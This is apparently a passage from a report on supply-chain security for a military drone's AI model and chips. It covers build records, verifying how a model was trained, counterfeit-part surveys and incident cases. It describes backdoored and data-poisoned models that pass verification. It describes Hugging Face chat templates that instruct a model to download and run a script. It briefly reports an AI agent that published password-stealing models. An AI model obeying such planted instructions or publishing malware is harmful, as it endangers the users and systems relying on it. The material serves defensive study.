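| A thief signs malicious software with the contractor's key | Build record check, independent rebuild | Signature check |
| An intruder controls the build server | Independent rebuild | Signature and build record checks |
| A supplier poisons training pictures before delivering them | None of them | All of them |
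| The bill contains a false entry | A new scan, if the entry concerns delivered software | The signature on the bill |

A build record helps against a stolen key only if the buyer refuses software without a record and the thief cannot produce one. Since November 2025, pnpm, an npm-compatible package manager, has had an optional rule that rejects a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule against past attacks on npm. Only 17.5 per cent of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence, so the rule could not have flagged the rest. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but in 15 of those cases the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence. It also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

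Waiting before installing new releases was more effective. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. A closed network that receives updates slowly already has this protection, but only against attacks that somebody else discovers in the meantime. An attack aimed only at the drone's contractor could go unnoticed for much longer.

If an intruder controls the build server, the server signs a record that lists the correct source code and builder for a malicious file. A second company's rebuild would differ from that file, unless both companies use the same compromised tool, such as the altered copy of `strip` that spread through NixOS.

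If the supplier's pictures were already poisoned on delivery, their hashes still match. The bill of materials becomes useful once somebody discovers the poisoning, because the operator can look up which models used that dataset. Until then, the buyer has to rely on tests of the pictures and the model.

A false entry is hardest to detect when it concerns training data. A scan can reveal a software package that the contractor left out of the bill, but no scan of the weights can reliably list every image used in training. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each entry in an AI bill as declared, inferred or unresolved, so a buyer can at least see which entries rely on the supplier's statement.

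### Training that nobody can repeat exactly

An independent rebuild can rarely reveal an intruder on the machines that train the model, because computers round numbers after each addition and the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps four digits rounds the sum of 1,000 and 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds this to 1,001. A GPU performs many additions at once, in an order that can vary between runs, and the differences grow over millions of training steps.

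Repeating a training run usually produces different weights even when nobody has tampered with it, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. If an intruder poisons the data on the contractor's training machines, those machines can still sign the backdoored model and a build record for it. The signature is valid but contains no information about how the weights were produced. Cesarano and Monperrus use the term "verifiability gap" for a buyer's inability to establish independently that a model is what its producer claims. SLSA and in-toto do not close this gap, because they require the buyer to trust whoever signed the record.

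The eight cyber agencies' guidance, published in New Zealand as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, suggests that developers release a model's components and build instructions so that users can create the model themselves and compare checksums. This would work for converting or packaging a model, but ordinary training would produce a different checksum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions research on removing the differences that hardware introduces, which would make it possible to repeat training exactly. The buyer would still need the training data and a second set of machines.

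Cesarano and Monperrus identify three other gaps:

- **Versioning.** Nobody can reliably fix a whole set of compatible parts and return to it later. The drone's model may expect pictures scaled in a certain way, but no package manager knows this. An update to the scaling code could make the model less accurate without causing an error message.
- **Observability.** Operators often cannot detect a change in behaviour or find its cause. After an update, the drone might overlook more tanks while its speed and error logs look normal. Labelling every answer with the versions of the parts that produced it would help.
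- **Traceability.** Nobody can list everything that went into a model, or every model made from a dataset. In 2023, Stanford researchers found illegal images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures, but no software could trace all the models trained on it.

AI bills of materials make AI systems only partly traceable. They describe individual models and datasets without linking them across companies, and suppliers may have commercial or legal reasons to keep those links secret.

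### Checking how a model was trained

To keep the unrepeatable part as small as possible, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating training from the steps that always give the same result. A second company could then repeat the rounding of the drone's weights and confirm that the small model came from the large one. Only the training would need another kind of evidence.

In a statistical re-run, an inspector repeats the training several times and checks whether the delivered model falls within the normal variation. In a related method, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the inspector repeats short stretches of training between them. Xia and colleagues describe this second method as needing little compute, but its guarantee is only statistical. A backdoor from a few hundred poisoned examples might change the model's ordinary behaviour too little to stand out. If the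 poisoned examples were already in the training data, the inspector's own runs would reproduce the backdoor.

Attested training uses a trusted execution environment to sign a statement of what happened during training. Erfan and colleagues describe several such systems, including AICert, which ties the training settings and the hashes of the datasets to the finished model. The method is fast, but the buyer has to trust the chipmaker and anyone with physical access to the machine. A dishonest contractor has physical access to its own servers and could try to forge the statement, as the *TEE.fail* researchers did.

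Cryptographic proofs do not depend on trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince others that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that prevents later changes to the data and weights. Software then expresses the training as equations and produces a proof that they all hold.

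Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof for a whole training run in 0.18 seconds. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove a step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as to perform it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, which handles image classifiers. The times below come from different machines and settings, so they show only the rough scale.

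| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step of VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a language model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One fine-tuning step of a language model | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A test result of a language model with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds |

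If the drone's contractor needed 10,000 training steps and each proof took 15 minutes, producing the proofs one after another would take 104 days.

zkLLMPoT is cheaper because it does not prove the training at all. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the model did on them. The trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the test, because the commitment comes first. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of the proof, so a complete one could take longer. A backdoored model would also pass unless the auditor's data happened to contain the trigger.

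A full proof of training would expose a contractor who skipped a step or secretly used different data. It would not detect poison already in the data the contractor committed to using, so an honest contractor could supply a valid proof with a model that contains a backdoor planted by a data labeller.

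## Surveys and test purchases of counterfeit parts

The contractor can check a signature on the drone's AI model, but it identifies most chips by the name, part number and date printed on their cases. Anyone with sandpaper and a good printer can change these markings. Surveys, a Senate inquiry and undercover purchases give some idea of how often counterfeit parts reach military suppliers.

### How counterfeiters make their parts

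Counterfeiters get much of their raw material from electronic waste. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 hearing, describes the process in the Chinese city of Shantou. Workers strip chips from old circuit boards by hand, sometimes wash them in a river, and dry them on the pavement. They sand off the markings, recoat the top to hide the scratches, and print new markings. The buyer gets a recycled chip that looks new but has an unknown amount of wear.

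Counterfeiters can also re-mark unused chips, printing a higher speed or a wider temperature range on an ordinary part and charging the price of a better one. Cloning means copying a design and making the chip without permission. In overproduction, a factory hired to make 10,000 chips makes 12,000 and sells the extra 2,000 itself, perhaps untested.

Old weapons like the B-52 attract counterfeits because their maintainers need chips that are no longer in production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), a US Commerce Department survey, adds that redesigning a circuit board usually costs more than finding a substitute part, and that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had depleted the services' long-term stocks of spares. Buyers short of money and time therefore turned to unfamiliar sellers.

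### The Commerce Department survey of 2010

The US Navy's aviation command asked for the survey in 2007 because it suspected that more counterfeit and defective electronics were reaching its aircraft. The Bureau, which could compel companies to answer, received 387 responses covering 2005 to 2008 from chip makers, distributors, circuit board assemblers, defence contractors and military organisations. Of the respondents, 152 (39 per cent) had encountered counterfeits. The number of incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to an estimated 9,356 in 2008.

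Most of these incidents did not involve weapons. Chip makers reported 8,644 of the 9,356 incidents in 2008, often after learning that someone was selling fakes of their products. Industrial and consumer goods accounted for the largest numbers. An incident could involve one part or a thousand. The Bureau also counted suspected cases, and its definition of a counterfeit included defective parts sold as working ones. It acknowledged that better detection and record-keeping might explain some of the increase.

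Of 53 distributors without a chip maker's authorisation, 44 had encountered counterfeits, compared with 10 of 45 authorised distributors. Buying from an authorised distributor therefore seems to reduce the risk considerably without removing it.

### The Senate inquiry of 2012

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) asked several large defence contractors and some of their test laboratories which suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. It reported about 1,800 cases, involving more than a million parts from over 650 suppliers. Its staff followed roughly 100 cases back through the supply chain and traced more than 70 per cent of the parts to China. They could not visit the sellers there because China refused them visas.

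The inquiry could not estimate what share of military parts was counterfeit. It covered only some contractors, included only the counterfeits they had caught, and did not compare the number caught with the number of parts bought.

Suspect transistors in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter had gone from a company in Shenzhen to a British distributor, a Californian company, a Massachusetts broadcasting firm and then a recycler. The recycler sold them as new because they were in what looked like the original packaging. Neither the Navy nor Raytheon, which supplied the system, knew where they had come from.

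In another case, L-3 Communications noticed that the failure rate of a memory chip in its cockpit displays had risen from 8.5 to 27 per cent. By then it had installed chips from the suspect batch in more than 500 displays. The Chinese supplier had selected 18 genuine chips for testing and then sold more than 10,000 others. Because the supplier chose the sample, even a perfect test of it would have given no evidence about the rest of the batch.

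### Sixteen undercover purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, invented a company and applied to three websites where vendors sell military-grade parts. Two accepted it. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes 16 purchases of three kinds:

- seven orders for obsolete or rare parts;
- five for real parts with a date code later than the maker's last production run;
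- four for part numbers that did not exist.

GAO received offers from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. For each order, it chose from the lowest-priced vendors the first that gave enough information to complete a purchase. All 16 orders went to vendors in China, and parts arrived for every order. A laboratory tested the parts from the 12 orders that used real part numbers and judged all of them suspect counterfeits. The other four orders used part numbers that did not exist, so any parts supplied for them had to be fake.

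The company that tested the parts, SMT Corp., was an independent parts distributor and so a potential competitor of such vendors, but chip makers separately confirmed that several of the date codes were impossible. GAO's selection of parts and sellers is a larger obstacle to estimating a counterfeit rate, because it asked for hard-to-find parts, sometimes with impossible dates, and bought from the cheapest sellers. GAO warned that the results could not show how common counterfeits were, but they do show that a buyer who shops this way is likely to be cheated.

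### Reports up to 2026 and the chip shortage

ERAI, a company that collects reports of faulty and counterfeit parts, recorded 1,055 parts in 2024, the most since 2015 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*). The total fell to 748 in 2025, but the 2024 figure included 248 parts that the US government had reported in one batch (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*). Without that batch, the decrease would have been 7.4 per cent. About 69 per cent of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits, and the rest had only failed to meet their specifications.

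About 60 per cent of the parts were obsolete, but 36 per cent were still in production. The most frequently reported type was programmable logic, which includes FPGAs like the one that might handle the drone's camera. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80 per cent of the reports, so the figures reflect what these businesses examine and choose to disclose.

Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips and accelerators scarce. Smith's *2024 Numbers Crunch* describes how shortages and long delivery times push buyers towards riskier online sellers. ERAI's figures do not so far show that the scarcity has helped counterfeiters. Reports fell in 2025 while global chip sales grew by about 26 per cent, and reports of memory chips decreased slightly. Akhoundov suggests that high-end AI components, which accounted for about 35 per cent of the growth in sales, are too complex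 and tightly regulated to fake easily. The figures end in 2025, and a buyer may not discover a fake until it fails, so they cannot rule out an increase in 2026.

Recent government audits do not show how common counterfeit parts are. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Navy Defective Parts and Contractor Restitution* (2026) examined 1,649 defective parts under 21 stock numbers. For 20 of the 21, Navy staff had either searched their stocks for more defective parts or had a good reason not to. But the auditors did not select the parts at random, and defective parts are not necessarily counterfeit. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) found that the main federal purchasing database gives little information about where goods are made, although more than 200,000 suppliers contribute to military products.

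### What each test misses

A laboratory usually starts with the cheapest tests and leaves the destructive ones until later. The last column gives GAO's results for the 12 orders it had tested.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Orders that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Sanding, new coatings, blurred logos, bent legs | Clean clones, overproduced chips, careful re-marking | 12 of 12 |
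| X-ray of the package | Silicon of the wrong size, different internal wiring | Used or re-marked chips with the right silicon, overproduced chips | 3 of 12 |
| Opening the package | Another maker's name or part number on the silicon | Used, re-graded or overproduced chips with the right silicon, exact clones | 9 of 12 |
| Electrical test | Dead chips, wrong functions | Used chips that still work, good clones, overproduced chips | Not done |

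Visual inspection worked best, but probably because these were crude fakes from cheap sellers. The X-rays here show only the outline of the silicon and its connections, in far less detail than the experimental methods for imaging circuits. Opening one memory chip revealed silicon from a competitor of the company named on the case. The three orders that passed this test were all for that type of chip and apparently contained the right silicon. Two of them were still fraudulent, because the maker's records showed that it last shipped the chip in 2003, while the cases were dated 2006 and 2007.

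Electrical tests are a weak defence against recycled chips. Among the suspected counterfeits reported to ERAI in 2025, 24 per cent had passed an electrical test and 12 per cent had failed one. The rest apparently had no electrical result on file, so about two-thirds of the parts with a result had passed. That share may be too high, because ERAI does not class a part as counterfeit if an electrical failure is the only evidence, or too low, because companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. The chip maker Xilinx told the Senate committee that counterfeits of its devices might work at first but nobody could predict how long they would last.

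An overproduced chip from the original production line can pass all four tests and can be identified only from the maker's records of what it ordered and sold.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes rules for avoiding and detecting counterfeit parts. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) reports that the Defense Department adopted the AS5553 standard in 2009, and that AS6081 covers distributors. Both favour buying from the original maker or an authorised seller. If that is impossible, the buyer should choose tests based on the supplier's risk and the part's importance. A Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, combines the test results into a score that gives more weight to the more reliable tests.

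### Marks and ownership records

A hard-to-copy mark could make some of this testing unnecessary. In 2014 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called SHIELD to develop a sliver of silicon about a tenth of a millimetre wide and costing less than a cent. A chip maker would seal it inside the package. An inspector's probe would supply power and send a challenge, which the sliver would answer using a secret key, as a device does in attestation. Sensors would record attempts to remove or open the chip. SHIELD does not appear to have become a standard feature of commercial chips.

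In 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys most of the US military's spare parts, began requiring suppliers to mark certain microchips with plant DNA, and it later took over the marking. A mark that a distributor or the DLA applies shows who handled the chip, but not who made it.

Even a perfect mark from the chip maker would protect only chips made after its introduction, not the discontinued chips that old weapons need. Buyers of those chips depend on records of every previous owner, and the helicopter's transistors show how quickly such records can disappear.

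### GIDEP and missing reports

The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) is a web database in which US agencies and companies warn each other about bad parts. If one contractor reports a re-marked memory chip, others can search their own stocks for chips from the same seller. Reporting was voluntary until the Defense Department made it compulsory for its agencies in 2013 and for many contractors in 2014. Reports were then due within 60 days.

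The Senate committee counted only 271 reports for 2009 and 2010. According to Federal Contracts Report (2012), 15 per cent of the 1,800 cases had reached GIDEP, which matches 271 divided by 1,800. If some of the reports concerned other cases, the true share was lower.

Compulsory reporting did not raise the numbers. GAO found 526 reports of suspected counterfeits for the fiscal years 2011 to 2015, most of them from the first two years. Officials and contractors attributed part of the decline to more careful buying. That may be true, but GAO also found clear signs of under-reporting:

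- The DLA supplies about 90 per cent of the military's repair parts but submitted nine reports in five years. The Army and Air Force submitted none and said they relied on their contractors.
- Military staff had labelled 268 entries in another quality database as suspected counterfeits. Only ten had clearly reached GIDEP.
- ERAI received more than 4,000 reports over roughly the same period, over seven times as many as GIDEP. It also covers commercial buyers, so the whole difference is not under-reporting, but it lets companies report anonymously.

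The DLA also required stronger evidence than other agencies did before filing a report, which caused delays. Nearly half of all reports did not name the supplier, and agencies often withheld their reports from industry. A contractor checking GIDEP before buying the drone's chips could therefore have missed a warning the government already had.

### Why these figures say little about sabotage

Counterfeiters are after money, so they spend only what it takes to get a fake past the buyer's inspection. This is why fakes have flaws such as sanded tops and impossible dates. A saboteur, by contrast, wants the part to pass every test and then fail, or leak a secret, at a chosen moment. The best starting point for sabotage is a new chip with the right markings, the right silicon and normal behaviour, which the usual counterfeit tests would not flag. Finding the altered circuit would require the much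 more detailed methods that researchers use to look for hardware Trojans.

Counts of counterfeit parts include only those that somebody recognised as suspicious, so they mostly reflect careless or crude work. A change in the number of counterfeit reports would not show whether sabotage had become more or less common. Buying only from authorised distributors keeps out many recycled chips but does not stop a Trojan that a foundry added to the maker's own product.

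The inquiries do provide evidence that a saboteur could get parts into military systems. L-3 bought more than 28,000 parts that had come from one Shenzhen company through a Californian distributor, and by the time of the committee's hearing it had not worked out which military systems half of them had gone into. A saboteur using the same route would have had little control over which aircraft received the part, unless they knew that a contractor was looking for a scarce chip and offered to supply it.

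## Case reports of compromised and allegedly compromised components

Counts of counterfeit parts are a poor measure of sabotage, so the best public evidence comes from individual incidents. In some, investigators published the altered component or a seller pleaded guilty. In others, the only evidence is anonymous testimony or a government's suspicion.

### Early software cases

In 2019, intruders broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. From early 2020, they used a malicious program on the company's build server. According to a January 2021 analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, the program waited until the server compiled Orion, swapped one source file for a malicious version, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the compromised software and sent it as a routine update to as many as 18,000 customers, including US government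 departments. FireEye, another security company, discovered the attack in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own offices. The update's signature was valid, but an independent rebuild from the stored source code would have produced a different file.

XZ Utils is a small compression package that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Checking signatures would not have exposed it, since Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. Comparing the release with the public source code would have revealed an extra build script,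 but a reviewer would still have had to recognise it as malicious.

In December 2022, an attacker compromised the nightly version of PyTorch, an AI framework. This experimental version, published every night, needed a package called torchtriton from the PyTorch developers' own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public registry PyPI, and the package manager gave PyPI's copy priority. For five days, Linux users who installed the nightly version also got a program that could collect their login keys and other files. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected. A contractor that checked the download against a recorded hash of the genuine torchtriton would have rejected the fake.

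In a December 2024 case closer to the drone, attackers put cryptocurrency-mining code into ultralytics, a package for training and running YOLO object detectors. According to PyPI's later analysis, the attackers first exploited the project's build system to release the code, then uploaded more malicious versions with an old access token that nobody had revoked. Both methods reappeared in 2026, in two attacks on one project.

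### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives other software a single way to call many companies' language models. It would not fly on the drone, but the contractor might use it in a mission-planning tool or in its engineers' coding tools. A group calling itself TeamPCP compromised it through a security scanner:

1. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes. Besides writing SBOMs, Trivy looks for vulnerabilities.
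2. LiteLLM's build system installed the newest Trivy on every run without checking its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.
3. Trivy ran in the same environment as the other build steps, where it could read the passwords for publishing releases. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list this shared environment, the long-lived passwords and the unfixed Trivy version as the three main causes.
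4. On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen passwords to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI themselves, bypassing LiteLLM's build system.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched for login keys and for cloud and database passwords, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

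The attackers made a mistake that exposed the theft, which could otherwise have gone on for much longer. Each time the malicious code ran, it started a new Python process that ran the code again, until the computer ran out of memory. A user whose machine froze traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes instead. PyPI's figure seems more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and blocked the package itself. Before the block, users and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

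Download counts do not measure how many organisations lost data. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, a security company, found an archive of 433,909 stolen files connected with 2,488 business domains. The headline probably overstates LiteLLM's role, because SOCRadar (2026) found that 95 per cent of the affected organisations appeared in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The attackers must have reached most of them earlier, through Trivy. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was the first victim to confirm a breach linked to LiteLLM, according to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026).

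A user who had locked LiteLLM to a specific version and hash would not have received the malicious code. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and the software it depends on, was safe because it specified exact versions. Comparing the release with the public source code would also have exposed the attack, since the attackers never changed that source. PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example for three days.

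### LiteLLM, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, replaced long-lived passwords and began signing its Docker images. Seven months later, its release system built, signed and published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a mistake in May, when someone at the company put a file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.

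On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental internal system, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories, and the attacker used this control to steal two engineers' tokens. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to speed up releases, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the original rule even if LiteLLM had kept it.

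| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malicious scanner in the build system | Exposed key that nobody had cancelled |
| Who published the release | The attackers, with stolen passwords | LiteLLM's release system, on the attacker's orders |
| Signed by LiteLLM's system | No | Yes |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Malicious code in the public source | No | No |

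Requiring LiteLLM's signature would have protected a buyer against the March method but not the October one. Waiting a day before installing would have kept out both releases.

Comparison with the source would also have worked in October, but only if the tester read carefully. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release's source archive with the public code and found five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, genuine releases, so a tester used to seeing them could easily have dismissed the fifth. The fifth file contained one extra line, which made the build software copy in a folder of malicious code. That folder was missing from the source archive and appeared only in the finished packages.

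In November, LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, as Sigstore does. Attackers can no longer copy the signing key, but the October attacker did not need to copy one.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that three days after the March attack, the same campaign compromised telnyx, a package for a communications service. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (May 2026) reports that researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages that month, including the official package for using Mistral AI's models.

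### Malicious files in model repositories

Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when loaded. The 2026 cases are more varied.

In May, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a Hugging Face repository with a similar name. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. HiddenLayer found the repository among the site's most popular (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). It had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that the attackers inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. A contractor that treated popularity as a sign of safety would have been misled, but could have avoided the malware by checking that the repository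 belonged to OpenAI's account.

A November case involved GGUF, a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. Loading a GGUF file does not normally run code, but the file contains a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's message in the form the model expects. The security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

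In two of the five models, the attacker had appended a Windows program to the file after the weights. The template made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract and run the program if the user pasted the command into Windows. In the other three, the template responded to a question containing "What is" by instructing the model to download and run a script, which works only if the user has let the model operate the computer. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Antivirus software and pickle scanners flagged none of them.

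The attacker uploaded the first two models with clean templates on 22 November and replaced the templates with malicious ones four days later. Anyone who checked the original template but not the update would have missed the change. Comparing the new template's hash with a recorded hash of the original would have revealed it. Five repositories in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but malspark scanned only templates and attached data, so it could not have detected backdoors in weights.

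The same month, an AI agent published fake models containing password-stealing code on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent ran the code on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and leaked its access keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and investigators found no victims.

In July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had itself been attacked with an AI agent, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *This one was different from anything we had handled before*. If an intruder there replaced a model but kept its name, a hash published on the same site would offer no protection.

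In all these repository cases, the attackers used a model as bait or packaging for ordinary malware. None retrained a model to make a particular mistake, which is what an enemy of the drone's operator would want.

### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

The best-documented hardware case in US military supply was a fraud. Onur Aksoy, who ran a group of companies in Florida and New Jersey, imported tens of thousands of used or low-grade network devices from suppliers in China and Hong Kong and sold them as new Cisco products. The suppliers had altered older models to look like newer, more expensive ones. Aksoy pleaded guilty in 2023, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The US Justice Department said some of the devices ended up in systems supporting the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber.

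Customs officers began seizing the seller's shipments in 2014, and Cisco sent him seven letters demanding that he stop, but he kept selling until investigators searched his warehouse in 2021. Buyers could have avoided the devices by using authorised sellers or checking the serial numbers with Cisco.

The Justice Department also said that the suppliers had added components to get around Cisco's checks for genuine hardware and licensed software. A 2020 study by the security company F-Secure examined how this can work in two counterfeit Cisco switches from an unrelated case. One had an extra circuit that changed data on its way from a memory chip to the processor, so that the switch's secure boot accepted altered software. The owner discovered the counterfeits only because they stopped working after an update. F-Secure found no backdoor in either switch and concluded that the counterfeiters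 were after money. A spy could have used the same modification, and a remote check that relied on the switch's own start-up process might have missed it.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the pager operation.

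The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Reuters reported in October 2024 that each battery pack contained a thin sheet of about six grams of plastic explosive between two battery cells. The igniter contained no metal, so X-rays did not reveal it. Because the battery was not a known product, the attackers had also created online shops and discussions about it for a cautious buyer to find.

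Hezbollah inspected the pagers, according to Reuters, and passed some through airport scanners to see whether they set off an alarm. It also noticed that the batteries ran down quickly, but did not regard this as a security problem. The capacity printed on the label was about a quarter of what battery experts would expect for a battery of that weight. Cutting open a few battery packs, or weighing them and measuring their capacity, would probably have exposed the attack.

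The radios carried the name of the Japanese maker Icom and the number of a model Icom had discontinued about ten years earlier. Like the maintainers of old weapons, the buyer was looking for equipment the original maker no longer supplied.

The attackers controlled the supplier, so they did not need to break into a factory or alter a chip. All the pagers came from the same source and had the same modification, so comparing one with another from the same delivery would not have revealed it. A defence ministry has better access to genuine makers than Hezbollah does, but a small contractor buying drone batteries may know as little as Hezbollah did about who really made them.

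### The Actel ProASIC3 chip

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. The chip was the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel sold to military and civilian customers. Skorobogatov and Woods sent commands to its test connection and measured tiny changes in power use to find which undocumented commands had an effect. This led them to a secret key that, they reported, switched off protections and let them read or change the chip's configuration.

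Some news reports blamed China. Skorobogatov and Woods had no evidence for that and attributed the function to Actel's own designers. Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued that it was most likely a factory-testing feature of the kind many chips have. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that it had not designed any feature to get around users' security. It said the internal test functions were disabled in chips it shipped, and that nobody could enter the test mode on a customer's programmed chip without that customer's passcode.

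The researchers and the maker agreed that the chip had internal test functions but disagreed about who could reach them. The published evidence does not suggest that a foundry added the function or that anyone intended to harm users. If the researchers were right about the key, though, the function was dangerous whatever its purpose, because anyone who captured a drone with this chip could have copied or altered its design. Comparing the silicon with the layout would not have exposed the function, because the layout included it. A buyer would have had to ask the maker for a list of test functions and pay a laboratory to look for others.

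### Supermicro

Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company. According to the article, the chip gave outsiders a way into the servers, about 30 companies were affected, and Amazon and Apple had found such chips in 2015. Bloomberg said it had 17 sources, but it did not name any who had seen the chips.

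Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusually detailed terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards, including types described in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021 with some named sources, who said US officials had briefed them about tampering with Supermicro products. Supermicro also rejected the 2021 article.

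The attack is technically possible. In December 2018, security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated how a small device on the right connection could change a server's firmware as the server read it. But nobody has publicly produced an altered board from the alleged operation, although many companies with reason to examine the boards should have had them. The claim of an actual operation is therefore unproven and looks doubtful. A buyer worried about such a chip can compare photographs and X-rays of a board with the maker's drawings, which is much easier than searching inside a chip.

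### Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to report their location, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

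Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches either and should never have them. He argued that hackers could exploit a hidden control. Both sides had other interests in the dispute, since China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers.

There is no public reason to think that the H20 contains a backdoor, but Nvidia's statement cannot prove that it does not. Outsiders would find it very hard to check this by imaging the chip, because it is made on a much finer process than the 28 nm at which published imaging tests began to miss altered cells. Running the chip on an isolated network is more practical and would block commands sent over the internet, but it would not stop a backdoor triggered by a date or a calculation.

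### No confirmed foundry Trojan

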